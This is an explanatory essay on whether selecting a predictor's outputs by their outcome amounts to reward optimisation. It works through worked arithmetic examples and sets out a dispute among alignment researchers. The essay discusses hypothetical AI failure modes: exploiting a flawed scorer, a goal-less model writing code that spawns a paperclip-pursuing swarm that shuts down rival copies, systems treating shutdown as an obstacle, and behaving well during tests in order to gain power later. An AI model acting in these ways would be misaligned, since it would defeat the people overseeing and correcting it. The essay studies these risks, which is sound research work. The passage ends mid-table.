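# Whether selecting a predictor's outputs by their predicted outcome is reward optimisation in disguise

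## Predictors, rewards and the ways of selecting outputs

In machine learning, a predictor is a model trained to give the probability of what comes next in its data. A familiar example is a language model after the first stage of its training. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program can produce a whole essay, or a whole game of chess in notation, by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. The model's training uses no reward. Its error is large when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next, and the text's later effects on the world are not part of the calculation.

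Reinforcement learning is the usual way to get a system that achieves things, and it uses rewards. Much of AI safety research is about what goes wrong when a capable system pursues a high reward. A middle ground between prediction and reinforcement learning is to take a predictor and let through mostly its successful outputs. Selection here means any step that makes some of a predictor's outputs more probable because of their outcome or their score. Researchers disagree about whether a predictor under selection keeps the relative safety of prediction, or whether selection is reward optimisation in disguise.

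### Prediction and reinforcement learning

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a predictor as something that forecasts what a set of cameras will show. A language model's "camera" is the process that turned events in the world into internet text, and then into a scraped and filtered training set. Such a predictor can model people who plan and scheme without planning anything itself. Forecasting a chess player's next move well, for example, requires a model of someone trying to win. The predictor also accepts conditions, since a prompt fixes which part of the data the model continues from. This idealisation assumes that each output is the best available prediction and is never altered to make later predictions easier. The paper also lists several other things that a network with the same training might be doing internally, including deceiving its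 developers.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action or output in each situation. Any predictor becomes a policy once somebody acts on its outputs. For example, if somebody plays the moves that a predictor forecasts a grandmaster would make, the predictor is being used as a policy for playing chess.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error. The learner tries an output, receives a reward (a number for that step or output), and changes its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so that rewarded outputs become likelier. In tasks with many steps, what counts is the return, the total reward over an episode, because a move that earns nothing now may pay off forty moves later. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets this update beside the one for supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on worked examples. Supervised fine-tuning pushes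 up the log-probability of the demonstrator's answer. The basic reinforcement learning rule, the policy gradient, pushes up the log-probability of the model's own answer, multiplied by the reward:

∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y on query x, r is the reward, J is the average reward, ∇ is the direction of change in the weights, and E averages over queries and over answers drawn from the policy. An answer with reward 2 gets twice the push of an answer with reward 1, an answer with reward 0 gets none, and an answer with a negative reward is pushed down. Unlike in imitation, the answers come from the model instead of a demonstrator, and the reward multiplies each push. The two methods differ less than their names suggest, which is one reason for the dispute.

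The number r is whatever the measuring apparatus delivers, such as points in a video game or a rating from a second network that has learned to predict what human judges like. A score is any such number, measured or predicted, that people use to select outputs. The true value of an output is how good it is by the standard people actually care about, and it can differ from the score. An essay on the AI Alignment Forum, *safety considerations for online generative modeling*, gives a simple example. Adjusting an image to maximise a trained classifier's "cat" score produces a mess of whiskers, ears and fur that looks nothing like a cat. But a predictor of images, asked for a picture that would carry the caption "cat", produces an ordinary cat.

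The classifier worked reasonably well on ordinary photographs. It failed on images unlike anything in its training data, and searching hard for a high score finds such images. The loss of true value from selecting hard on an imperfect score is called the Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

### The hope for predictors, and the gap in performance

Predictors seemed to avoid this problem. According to the same essay, human data reflect standards that nobody wrote into the score. If the people in the data never knock over vases, a model of those people will rarely knock over vases, even where the score ignores breakages. Such a model is also less likely to come up with new behaviour, including deception and resistance to shutdown. The essay presents these arguments as a sketch that deserves experiments, which is a fair assessment. Hubinger and colleagues add that, for a network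 that already models the world well, "predict the data" is a very short instruction, much shorter than "satisfy human preferences", so training is less likely to settle on some simpler goal that only looks right.

The most developed version of the hope began with *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposed a "Scientist AI", a question-answering system whose only actions are to compute the probabilities of answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turned the proposal into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor is disinterested in that its training depends only on a fixed dataset and a prior (the probabilities held before seeing the data), and the effects of its answers, once people use them, never feed back into the weights. They do not trust an ordinary language model in the same way, because training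 on human text may teach it human drives along with human facts. Their design therefore records most sources as "someone claimed this" and has the predictor estimate whether the claim is true. They also concede that their guarantees do not stop people from building the predictor into an agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. That concession matters more for the present question than the guarantees do, because selection happens mostly outside the part of the system they cover.

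People have a strong motive to select, because a plain predictor performs roughly as well as its data. One trained on recordings of people playing the Atari game Breakout will play like a typical person. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) compared plain imitation with selection for high return in simulated robot tasks, on a scale where 100 is an expert. One of their datasets came from the practice runs of a learner on its way to middling skill, so it included a lot of clumsy movement. On a one-legged hopping robot, plain imitation of those data scored 27.6, while a predictor trained on the same data and then asked for high-return behaviour scored 82.7. On a running robot, the scores were 4.3 and 36.6.

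The gap nearly vanished when all the data came from a single middling policy (63.9 against 67.6 for the hopper, 43.1 against 42.6 for the runner). Selection helps most when the data contain both good and bad behaviour to choose between.

A predictor is usually only as good as its data, but there is at least one clear exception. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed in *Transcendence* (2024) that a predictor trained on chess transcripts can sometimes outplay every player in its dataset. It does this through low-temperature sampling, which makes already probable moves more probable. A plausible explanation is that most players would usually avoid any one player's blunder, so the predictor rarely plays it. This sampling uses no score or outcome at run time, so some of the improvement people want from a predictor doesn't require selecting outputs by outcome.

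It is uncertain how much is available that way. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a 2026 essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), states the pessimistic view starkly. It allows only two practical explanations of how an AI could accomplish impressive things. Either the AI copies what skilled humans do, or it searches for actions that bring about some result. On this view, copying is not ruthless by default, because most humans are not, but it never gets far past the human data. Searching does, but it turns "it's good if the human is happy" into a drive to make the human happy by any means, including forcible drugging.

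If both halves are right, the safe method is too weak, and using the stronger one would be unsafe. The first half is less certain. A commenter on the essay objects that a good enough copy of human beings would also copy the way they invent things. Current systems cannot settle the question because developers now also use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of all the major general-purpose models, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, from the AI news site Transformer.

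### Four ways of selecting outputs

Selection promises a way out: keep the predictor, and get more from it than its average. Four schemes come up again and again.

In return conditioning, a predictor predicts which action would come next, given that the episode ends with a stated return. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on episodes that paired each action with the total reward still to come, then supplied a high total and carried out the predicted actions. They used a transformer, the network design behind language models, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a much smaller and simpler network does about as well on most of the tasks, so the performance seems to come from the conditioning.

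Best-of-n means drawing n outputs from the predictor and keeping the one with the highest score. All selection happens after the predictor has produced the outputs, and it doesn't change the predictor's weights.

Filtered fine-tuning trains a model to imitate only outputs whose outcomes passed a test. Reward-weighted regression is similar but weights each example in proportion to its reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats the two as one family, in which failures get zero weight, and notes that in well-known versions such as STaR and ReST, the language model writes its own training examples.

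Planning with a learned model uses the predictor only to forecast. A separate program proposes actions, gets the predictor's forecast for each, and takes the action with the best forecast. Hubinger and colleagues warn against this use in particular. If the program chooses the action predicted to lead to the most happy people on camera, it may choose one after which people merely look happy on camera.

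Each of these schemes releases outputs with different probabilities from those the predictor alone would give them. The standard measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the natural logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one, and is measured in nats.

Suppose a predictor gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and selection changes this to 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is

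0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

The divergence is 0 if selection changes nothing. It also depends on the order in which the two distributions are compared. The convention here is to put the distribution after selection first and measure its divergence from the original predictor, so a change from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each gives 0.511 nats. The divergence would be infinite if selection gave weight to an output to which the predictor assigned zero probability.

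KL divergence is a common measure of optimisation pressure, meaning how far selection moves outputs away from what the unselected predictor would produce. It does not measure whether the change is an improvement. For example, if a predictor gives equal probability to a true answer and a flattering lie, raising the true answer's probability to 0.9 produces a divergence of 0.368 nats, and so does raising the lie's probability to 0.9. A small divergence means that the outputs still resemble the predictor's, but whether they are better depends on the score used to select them.

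### The dispute, and an example to test it on

Much of the present dispute goes back to exchanges in 2022 about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's judgements of a model's outputs. Some researchers thought RLHF was more dangerous than getting good outputs by conditioning or filtering. That December, Buck (2022) wrote in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* that RLHF did not seem worse than careful prompting, or than generating 100 outputs and having a second model choose the best. Several commenters disagreed, and the thread under the post is still a good place to read both sides.

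If reinforcement learning is dangerous simply because it selects outputs for their results, then return conditioning, best-of-n, filtered fine-tuning and planning all share that danger once they work well. A developer who replaced reinforcement learning with one of them would lose convenience without gaining safety. If the danger instead depends on how strong the selection is, or on whether it changes the weights, then the choice of method affects safety, and applying moderate selection to a trustworthy predictor's outputs might be sensible.

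The answer can differ among the four schemes. Hubinger and colleagues regard fine-tuning on high-reward outputs as essentially the same as a direct reinforcement learning update, but in the same work they call careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work out of a language model.

A small invented example lets readers check such claims with arithmetic. Someone asks a predictor for a plan, and the predictor writes one of three possible plans. A scorer, such as a rating model or a hurried human judge, gives each plan a number.

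| Plan | Probability | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.099 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.001 | 10 | −10 |

Plan A is the ordinary answer and plan B a better one that turns up about a tenth of the time. Plan C does serious harm, and it gets the top score because it fools the scorer. Without any selection, the average true value is

0.900 × 1 + 0.099 × 2 + 0.001 × (−10) = 0.900 + 0.198 − 0.010 = 1.088.

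The average score is 1.108, so on average the scorer overrates the predictor's plans by only 0.020, and all of that error comes from plan C. Somebody who drew 200 plans and compared each one's score with its true value would have about an 82% chance of never seeing plan C, in which case they would report that the scorer made no errors. Yet plan C has the highest score, even though plan B has the highest true value.

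## The argument that reliable success is optimisation

The argument against the four schemes starts from the observation that anyone who wants to get plan B more than a tenth of the time has to do something to the predictor or its outputs that makes plan B more likely.

1. An unselected predictor reproduces the returns found in its data.
2. A scheme that reliably does better must let information about outcomes decide which outputs appear.
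3. Letting outcomes decide which outputs appear is outcome optimisation.
4. The dangers that people blame on reward maximisers, such as unforeseen means and exploitation of the score, come from that selection and not from the algorithm that performs it.

If all four premises hold, the schemes share the dangers of reinforcement learning to the extent that they work.

Gillen, an alignment researcher, reaches much the same conclusion in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* and admits two earlier mistakes. The first was to reason that a language model without goals has no goals to be misaligned, so people could use it safely. Gillen still thinks this was about right for existing models, but not for a model capable of doing research. Such a model has to get past unforeseen obstacles, which it can only do if its choice of actions depends, somewhere in the computation, on the intended outcome. The second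 mistake was to measure danger by the amount of reinforcement learning in a model's training. Gillen argues that once we know a system is highly capable, we already know it contains some goal-directedness, and we learn little more from how it was trained.

### Doing better than the data

Premise 1 follows mostly from arithmetic. If a predictor's probabilities match the data in every situation, and somebody acts on random draws from them, then good and bad episodes come up as often as they did in the data and the average return is the same. Real predictors do worse, because an error can lead them into situations that the data hardly cover. They can also beat the average if the prompt picks out a higher-return part of the data. For example, a chess predictor plays better after a header naming two grandmasters than after one naming two beginners. Whoever writes the grandmaster header uses knowledge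 about who tends to win, which is already a mild form of selection.

Premise 2 needs more care. Let p(x) be the predictor's probability for output x, q(x) the probability of x under some scheme, and s(x) the score of x. The scheme's gain in average score, summed over all outputs, is

gain = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] · s(x).

A positive gain means that the scheme has, on balance, moved probability towards higher-scoring outputs. A scheme can do this without any information about scores. Low-temperature sampling did so when it let Zhang and colleagues' chess predictor outplay the players whose games it was trained on, but the same method can lower the average score elsewhere. If we apply it to the three invented plans by squaring each probability and rescaling, Plan A comes up 98.8% of the time and the average score drops from 1.108 to 1.012.

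So premise 2 is false for a single fixed target like winning at chess. The word "reliably" can rescue it, if it means success at whatever target somebody sets. To see why, reverse all the scores, so that s(x) becomes −s(x). A scheme that never consults the score releases the same outputs as before, so its gain turns into a loss of exactly the same size. It follows that no such scheme can gain on both the original scores and the reversed ones. A scheme that does well under either must be using information about the scores. (Even low-temperature sampling is not entirely innocent here. Somebody who adopts it because it won more games has used outcomes to choose the method.)

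### Three senses of "optimises outcomes"

"Outcome optimisation" has at least three meanings, so Premise 3 is not the harmless definition it appears to be. A system optimises an outcome by behaviour if it reliably brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite obstacles. It optimises by procedure if, when it acts, it compares options by their actual or predicted outcomes. It optimises by disposition if it would keep pursuing the outcome in new situations, including ones where nobody asked it to.

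Researchers who try to measure goal-directedness run into similar distinctions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) examines to what extent an observer can see a system as optimising any goal, rather than which goal it pursues. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". On this view, no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent, and we can only report how well that description fits. The paper also examines the system's internals and discusses the related idea that goal-directed models should adapt well to unfamiliar settings.

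According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), both the behavioural and the mechanistic approach struggle to distinguish a goal from a more finely specified one. For example, "win the game" and "win the game, but never touch the power switch" produce identical records as long as the switch is out of reach. A record of success therefore doesn't show what the system would do in situations outside the record, which is what many safety questions are about.

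Three cases distinguish the senses of "optimisation": an imaginary device that resets time until a stated outcome occurs, a predictor that continues a grandmaster's chess game, and a search that finds a good output once by chance.

| Case | By behaviour | By procedure | By disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-resetting device | Yes | Yes | Only while the setting lasts |
| Predictor continuing a grandmaster's game | Yes, within chess | Unknown; training did not ask for it | No |
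| Search that succeeds once | No | Yes | No |

The device is the Outcome Pump, which Yudkowsky (2007) described in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. It isn't sentient. It contains a tiny time machine, and the user sets a reset probability for each outcome. If heads has a 99% chance of triggering a reset and tails has a 1% chance, the odds on a fair coin go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general,

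new probability of x ∝ p(x) × [1 − reset(x)],

where p(x) is the outcome's ordinary probability. The device does no learning and receives no reward, which makes it a very pure case of selection.

In Yudkowsky's story, the user is in a wheelchair and their mother is trapped in a burning building. The user sets the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the further the mother gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her broken body into the air. The pump also has a Regret Button, and any future in which the user presses it is almost certain to trigger a reset. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes the user. This looks like resistance to correction, though nothing in the device opposes the user. It happens because the futures that survive are mostly ones in which nobody presses the button. If the user rules out explosions, the mother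 falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality.

The formula suggests a narrower conclusion, because two outcomes with the same reset probability keep their original odds relative to each other. If the mother was originally fifty times more likely to be carried to the pavement by a firefighter than to land there dead, she still is. The explosion becomes the most likely outcome because the setting keeps favouring greater distance and nobody was around to attempt an ordinary rescue.

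With the invented plans, the result depends heavily on the pump's threshold. A pump that resets unless the score is at least 2 releases plan B 99% of the time and plan C 1% of the time, so the average true value is 1.88, well above the unselected predictor's 1.088. A pump that resets unless the score is 10 releases plan C every time. Both pumps optimise by procedure, but only the second is a disaster on average. A claim about the danger of selection therefore needs a measure of how strict the selection is, and premise 4 doesn't include one.

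In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay to correct a misreading. The essay is about how complex human values are, and so how much people would have to get a superintelligence to want. It was never meant to show that a superintelligence could not predict those values. The distinction matters for selection because a predictor might forecast perfectly well that the explosion would horrify people, but selecting by distance does not use that forecast, except to the extent that the predictor already gave ordinary human plans a higher probability.

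The grandmaster case raises a different problem for the argument. A good enough predictor of grandmasters would beat most opponents whatever they played, so it optimises by behaviour, at least within chess. But the selection happened earlier, when the grandmasters compared moves by where they led and somebody chose to record grandmasters instead of beginners. We can't tell from the network's results alone whether it runs a search of its own to forecast their moves. It has no lasting disposition to win, since after the opening moves of a beginner's game it would predict a beginner's blunders. If optimisation by behaviour were enough to make a system dangerous, this unselected predictor would already be as dangerous as the schemes, and replacing prediction with selection would make no difference.

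An example of a search that succeeds once is a program that draws five plans and keeps the one with the highest score. Plan C will be among the five about once in 200 runs, and the program will then release it. The program compares plans by score every time, but it does not reliably reach a score of 10. Reliability is good evidence that a scheme uses outcomes, but a single success can be enough to do damage, because plan C is just as harmful however rarely it appears.

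These cases show that the argument supports only some of the dangers covered by premise 4. Premise 2 infers that if a scheme reliably does better, its procedure uses outcomes somewhere. That inference is sound if "reliably" is read broadly. Premise 3 is true by definition if it refers to procedure. Such a procedure is enough to produce unforeseen means and exploitation of the score, as the Outcome Pump demonstrates. Other dangers that people associate with reward maximisers, such as behaving well during tests in order to gain power later, require a disposition that lasts from one situation to the next, which the first three premises do not establish.

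It is also unclear which system is optimising. In best-of-n, a separate program compares the scores, and the predictor never receives them. The predictor and that program together optimise by procedure, but the predictor alone may not, just as a trading system can optimise for profit while the calculator inside it only does arithmetic.

### Danger in the output, whatever produced it

The best case for premise 4 is a story in Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) about a text predictor that seems about as safe as such a system could be. It has no wants and no memory between runs. It can't follow a line of thought that would take a person more than about ten seconds, and it has no conception of itself as a particular machine in the real world.

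The user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model answers with a short program that prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all of the code.

The user reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the user had run it. The program might have crashed or placed a dozen unwanted orders. But one copy of the model might have suggested keeping track of the remaining time, which would have meant rebuilding the parent program. Other copies might have suggested more improvements, until one branch began storing its results in a database, found that it was better coordinated than the others, and shut them down. The result would be a swarm of programs relentlessly pursuing paperclips,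 built around a model that never had a goal and wrote the first program only because it was a good answer to the question.

Veedrac thinks the real source of danger is "optimality", meaning how close something comes to the best answer. Agents are a convenient tool that very good answers tend to use. Forbidding the model from calling itself achieves little, because the next-best answer is a program that calls some other model.

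If this is right, an output's danger depends on what it does when used. Plan C does the same harm whether it came from reinforcement learning, best-of-1,000 or one unlucky draw. That is a good reason to reject the idea that an output is safe because a predictor wrote it.

The story is weaker evidence that selection is to blame, because nobody in it ranks outputs by their outcome when the model is running, as Veedrac emphasises. Yudkowsky's essay is about a search over possible futures, whereas Veedrac's story has search only in the training that built the model and in the swarm that comes afterwards. The model has also had extra tuning for plausibility, informativeness and honesty, with human raters involved, so it isn't a pure predictor. Its prompt describes a smart and helpful language model, and the user asks it for "a better way". The tuning, the prompt and the request all favour better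 answers, and the story doesn't separate their effect from the effect of prediction alone.

It also assumes an answer far better than anything the predictor was trained to produce. Veedrac acknowledges this and calls it a coincidence. Premise 1 implies that such answers should be rare without selection. Someone who accepts premise 1 can agree that the paperclip program is dangerous and still doubt that an unselected predictor would often write a working one.

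In the comments under the post, one reader summarised its main idea as the claim that agency is "orthogonal" to optimisation power, meaning that a system can have any amount of one with any amount of the other. Veedrac called the summary reasonable. Another commenter, who found the post more like a story than an argument, called the claim "clearly false for any reasonable definitions of agency and optimization power". This commenter argued that people have to keep thinking while they carry out a plan, so it is misleading to imagine a planner that works out every step in advance, with agency involved only in the execution.

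Veedrac replied that the model in the story produces each step on demand rather than planning everything in advance. Being able to name a good next action, given what has happened so far, is still different from carrying it out or wanting someone to do so.

Veedrac seems right that agency and optimisation power are different abilities, but "orthogonal" is too strong. Agency will usually add to optimisation power on a long and uncertain task, because a system that acts learns the result and can use it to improve its next choice. However, Premise 4 requires only the weaker claim that selection can produce dangerous outputs even when the system that wrote them has no goals.

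Another commenter argued that most highly optimised outputs are harmless. Measuring a piece of wood to atomic precision might take dangerous capabilities, but the result is a number on paper. Veedrac answered that the number is harmless because the range of possible answers is narrow. If the request were instead for the shortest program that would get the measurement made, the range would include dangerous answers.

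This exchange bears on the four schemes because they choose from different ranges. Best-of-n can release only what the predictor proposes. If plan C had a probability of zero, drawing a million plans would never produce it. A planning program that generates its own candidate actions could try something the predictor would never have written. So part of the danger depends on the algorithm, specifically on where it gets its candidates, and premise 4 is wrong because it omits this.

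Another objection was that "general optimality" doesn't exist, since no compression method can shrink every book in a library of all possible books. Veedrac answered that this matters only in a world without patterns, and that where observations are related, a system can be generally better. That reply seems sufficient. Veedrac also distinguished being optimal from optimising. A best-fit line on a chart, for example, is optimal but doesn't do anything.

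The story is reassuring partly because the user refuses to run the program. An agent trying to get the program run would have been much harder to refuse, so in that respect the model is safer than an agent. But as a commenter pointed out, somebody could easily build a tool that runs such code at the press of a button. Coding agents now routinely run model-written programs, and automating that step removes the protection that the user's caution provided.

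### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that success on hard enough tasks brings something like goals with it, whereas Veedrac tries to explain danger without goals. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares defines "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, without reference to feelings or inner workings. An AI wants an outcome if it causes that outcome from many different starting setups and despite many different obstacles. People wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might reasonably start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

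Long tasks, such as a large and novel engineering project, are full of surprises. A system that switched to a new target after each one would never finish. According to Soares, it would therefore be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for an AI to succeed at such tasks without wanting things in this sense. An AI that is good at removing obstacles may then treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

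Soares adds that the target may differ from the one people trained for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they ended up wanting other things, such as good meals and the admiration of friends, and they invented birth control. Soares admits that the essay offers even less support for this claim than for the first.

The first claim is nearly true by definition, as Soares also says. Wanting in the behaviourist sense means behaving like an optimiser, and finishing long tasks in a surprising world is a demanding case of that. The step to shutdown is doubtful because it requires a disposition that extends beyond the task. One of Soares's examples is a chess program that reliably reaches checkmate whatever its opponent plays. A commenter replied that the program does nothing if the opponent flips the board over. Its disposition to overcome obstacles doesn't extend beyond the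 game.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a similar objection in the comments. Suppose a system is good at answering "Which action would maximise X?" If it gives equally good advice when asked about Y instead, people can control what it "wants" by changing the question. Arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants, so Christiano said the essay was switching between two meanings of "want".

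Defenders of Soares replied that nobody can write out a complete plan for a research project in advance, because each possible experimental result calls for a different next step and the tree of possibilities soon becomes unmanageable. Even a chess adviser can't list all its moves at the start of a game, because it has to see how the opponent responds to each one. An adviser for a large project must likewise keep running as the project unfolds, and it is then doing the work of an agent.

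A counter-proposal was to ask for only one good action at a time. In a six-month project, a person could rate how promising each hour of the AI's work looked. An AI trained on those ratings might come to aim at the reviewer's approval, or at something else, without aiming at the result six months away. It is uncertain how well this would perform compared with training on the final result.

The counter-proposal refutes the claim that every capable component must want the final outcome, but it doesn't make the whole arrangement safe. Somebody who repeatedly asks for the best next action and then carries it out has built a loop. That loop counts as an optimiser both by its behaviour and by its procedure, even if the adviser inside it would readily help with the opposite project tomorrow. While the loop runs, it can use unforeseen means and exploit a faulty score, just as the Outcome Pump can.

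In a review of the essay, Steven Byrnes agreed that long-term competence and goal-like behaviour go together, and thought this was already obvious to most readers. He listed three ways disaster might still be avoided. An AI could want both to finish a task and to act with integrity, and follow the second desire when the two conflict. Its desire to finish could have an internal form that doesn't make betrayal look attractive in new situations. Or people could keep humans in the loop and not build AIs that pursue long-term goals by themselves. Byrnes considered all three possible in principle but expected plenty of difficulty with each.

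The main disagreement is clearest in a discussion under Gillen's post, where one participant distinguished a system that works towards one fixed goal in every context from one that can work towards many goals, depending on the context. On this view, high capability implies the ability to pursue goals flexibly but not a single fixed goal, and the fixed goal is much more obviously dangerous.

The reply was that the flexible arrangement is unstable. A person who stops whatever they are doing to get ice cream whenever they see some will do worse at their other projects, notice this and try to change. Someone who ignores free money on Tuesdays will later regret it. Competent research requires at least some long-term goals, and those would create pressure to merge or remove conflicting goals.

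That pressure can work only if something carries it from one occasion to the next. The person in the example remembers Tuesday and can change their habits by Wednesday. Best-of-n on a fixed predictor has no obvious equivalent, because the predictor's weights are unchanged even after ten thousand selections, unless the selected outputs include notes that later runs will read. Filtered fine-tuning does have an equivalent, because each round updates the weights using the selected outputs. Experiments are needed to find out what that training teaches a model.

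## Conditioning on a high return

Of the four schemes, return conditioning looks the least like optimisation, because no program ranks the outputs and training consists entirely of prediction. Whether it still amounts to reward maximisation is partly a mathematical question, and researchers have answered much of it.

### From recorded episodes to a request

Each recorded episode is a series of states (situations) with an action taken in each. A program labels every step with the return, which is the total reward still to come, and a model learns to predict the recorded action from the state and the label. To use the model, someone supplies a high return as the label and carries out the predicted action. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the label, so a label of 90 points becomes 85 after a reward of 5.

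Training gives low-return episodes the same weight as high-return ones, unlike the policy gradient. An episode that earned 3 points is still a good example of how to earn 3 points.

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed the idea and named it for the way it swaps inputs and outputs. Ordinary methods take an action and predict the reward, whereas upside-down reinforcement learning takes a desired reward and produces an action. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built a working version. They illustrate it with a tiny world in which one action earns 1 point and ends the episode, while another earns 2 points but leads to a state where the only move loses 1. A request for 1 point in one step should produce the first action, and a request for 1 point over two steps should produce the second. With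 so few possibilities, the model only has to count:

probability of action a = (episodes from state s with return g that began with a) / (all episodes from state s with return g).

In larger problems there may be no recorded episode that matches the request, so a neural network has to generalise from similar ones.

The best-known version is the Decision Transformer of Chen and colleagues, which learns from a fixed set of recordings and also takes the recent history of states, actions and returns as input. In the game Pong and on simulated running and walking robots, it achieved almost exactly the return requested, over a wide range of requests. In the game Seaquest, it could sometimes achieve a higher return than the best episode in its data.

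A simpler method is to imitate only the best tenth of the episodes. On the robot tasks, Chen and colleagues found that this did as well as return conditioning (an average of 56.7 against 56.1). On Atari games, where they had much less data, it did far worse, scoring 28.5 on Breakout against 267.5. So return conditioning is roughly equivalent to copying the best episodes when data are plentiful, but when data are scarce it has the advantage of also learning how the game works from the bad episodes.

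### The policy that a request produces

Bayes' rule gives the exact policy that a perfectly trained model would follow. Let p(a | s) be the probability of action a in state s in the data, and let g be the requested return. There are two ways to write the probability of seeing both action a and return g from state s:

p(a | s) × P(g | s, a) = P(g | s) × p(a | s, g).

Dividing both sides by P(g | s) gives

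p(a | s, g) = p(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

The new policy is therefore the data's policy multiplied by a fraction. The fraction is how often return g follows action a in a given state, divided by how often it follows from that state in general. If an action doubles the chance of ending with return g, the action becomes twice as likely.

In the invented example, each plan has a different score, so requesting a score selects a single plan. A request for 2 always produces plan B, which has a true value of 2. This is slightly better than the Outcome Pump with a threshold of "at least 2", which produced plan C 1% of the time. A request for exactly 2 excludes plan C because its score is higher. A request for 10 always produces plan C, which has a true value of −10. The KL divergence from the original predictor is ln(1/0.099) = 2.31 nats for the first request and ln(1/0.001) = 6.91 nats for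 the second.

Return conditioning uses information about outcomes. If somebody reverses all the scores, they can reverse the request as well and get the opposite behaviour. But the fraction in the formula measures how often an action leads to exactly g, not how much reward it brings on average. Conditioning on 40 points therefore makes actions that usually lead to 60 less likely, even though a reward maximiser would favour them. An exponential tilt, which multiplies each output's probability by exp(score/β), also always favours the higher score. Because the fraction multiplies p(a | s), an action that never occurs in the data keeps a probability of zero.

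Chen and colleagues suggest that the method also avoids a common problem in reinforcement learning. Many methods estimate how good each action is and then search for the action with the highest estimate. That search tends to find actions whose estimates are too high, so designers add safeguards, such as deliberately pessimistic estimates. The Decision Transformer performed well without them, and Chen and colleagues conjecture that this is because it never searches for the maximum of a learned function. The conjecture is plausible, but the protection covers only errors in a learned estimate. If the recorded scores themselves are wrong, as with plan C, a request for a high score produces the wrongly scored plan.

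### When the request comes true

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when people get the return they ask for. They first assume unlimited data and a perfectly trained model, so that any remaining failure comes from the method itself. Their guarantee has three conditions:

1. The requested return occurs in the data. From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes end with it.
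2. The world is nearly deterministic. Each action in each state has a usual reward and a usual next state, and the chance of anything else is at most ε.
3. The request stays consistent. After each step it falls by exactly the reward received.

For episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, they prove that

average requested return − average achieved return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

The H² arises because a surprise can happen at any of H steps and can lower the return by up to H points. The term 1/α reflects how rare the requested return is. If one episode in a hundred ends with that return, and surprises also affect about one episode in a hundred, all of the successful episodes might be lucky accidents, in which case imitating them achieves nothing. If half of all episodes end with the requested return, with the same rate of surprises, luck can explain only a small share of them.

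The bound is useful only when ε is much smaller than α. With H = 10, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If α falls to 0.001, the bound rises to 100.2 points, which guarantees nothing. Requests for very high returns usually have a small α, so strong selection weakens the guarantee.

If the world is fully deterministic, ε is zero and so is the shortfall. If the data also contain the highest achievable return, conditioning on that return produces a policy that earns as much as perfect reward maximisation would, although return conditioning involves only prediction.

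Even in a deterministic world, the requirement that the return occurs in the data can be very hard to meet. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task in which the first decision leads to one of two places. The right action earns 1 point in the better place and 0.5 in the worse one, but the people or programs that produced the data rarely take it in the better place and often take it in the worse one. The chance of finishing with k points is proportional to 0.1^k after the better decision and to 0.25^k after the worse one, so a request for 3 points favours the worse decision by a factor of about 16. In a task of H steps, the request must exceed H/2 points to favour the better decision, because such a return is impossible in the worse place. With 20 steps, at most one recorded episode in ten billion would reach such a return.

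The standard alternative in reinforcement learning is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of a task and calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Dynamic programming can solve this task from data that covers each step, even if the data contains no whole successful episode.

### Luck that looks like choice

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give two one-step examples in which return conditioning fails even with unlimited data. The results below are for ε = 0.1 and a requested return of 1.

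| Example | Action | Share of the data | Reward | Share after asking for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Safe | 50% | Always 0.9 | 0% |
| First | Gamble | 50% | 1 with a 10% chance, otherwise 0 | 100% |
| Second | Good | 10% | 1 with a 90% chance, otherwise 0 | 50% |
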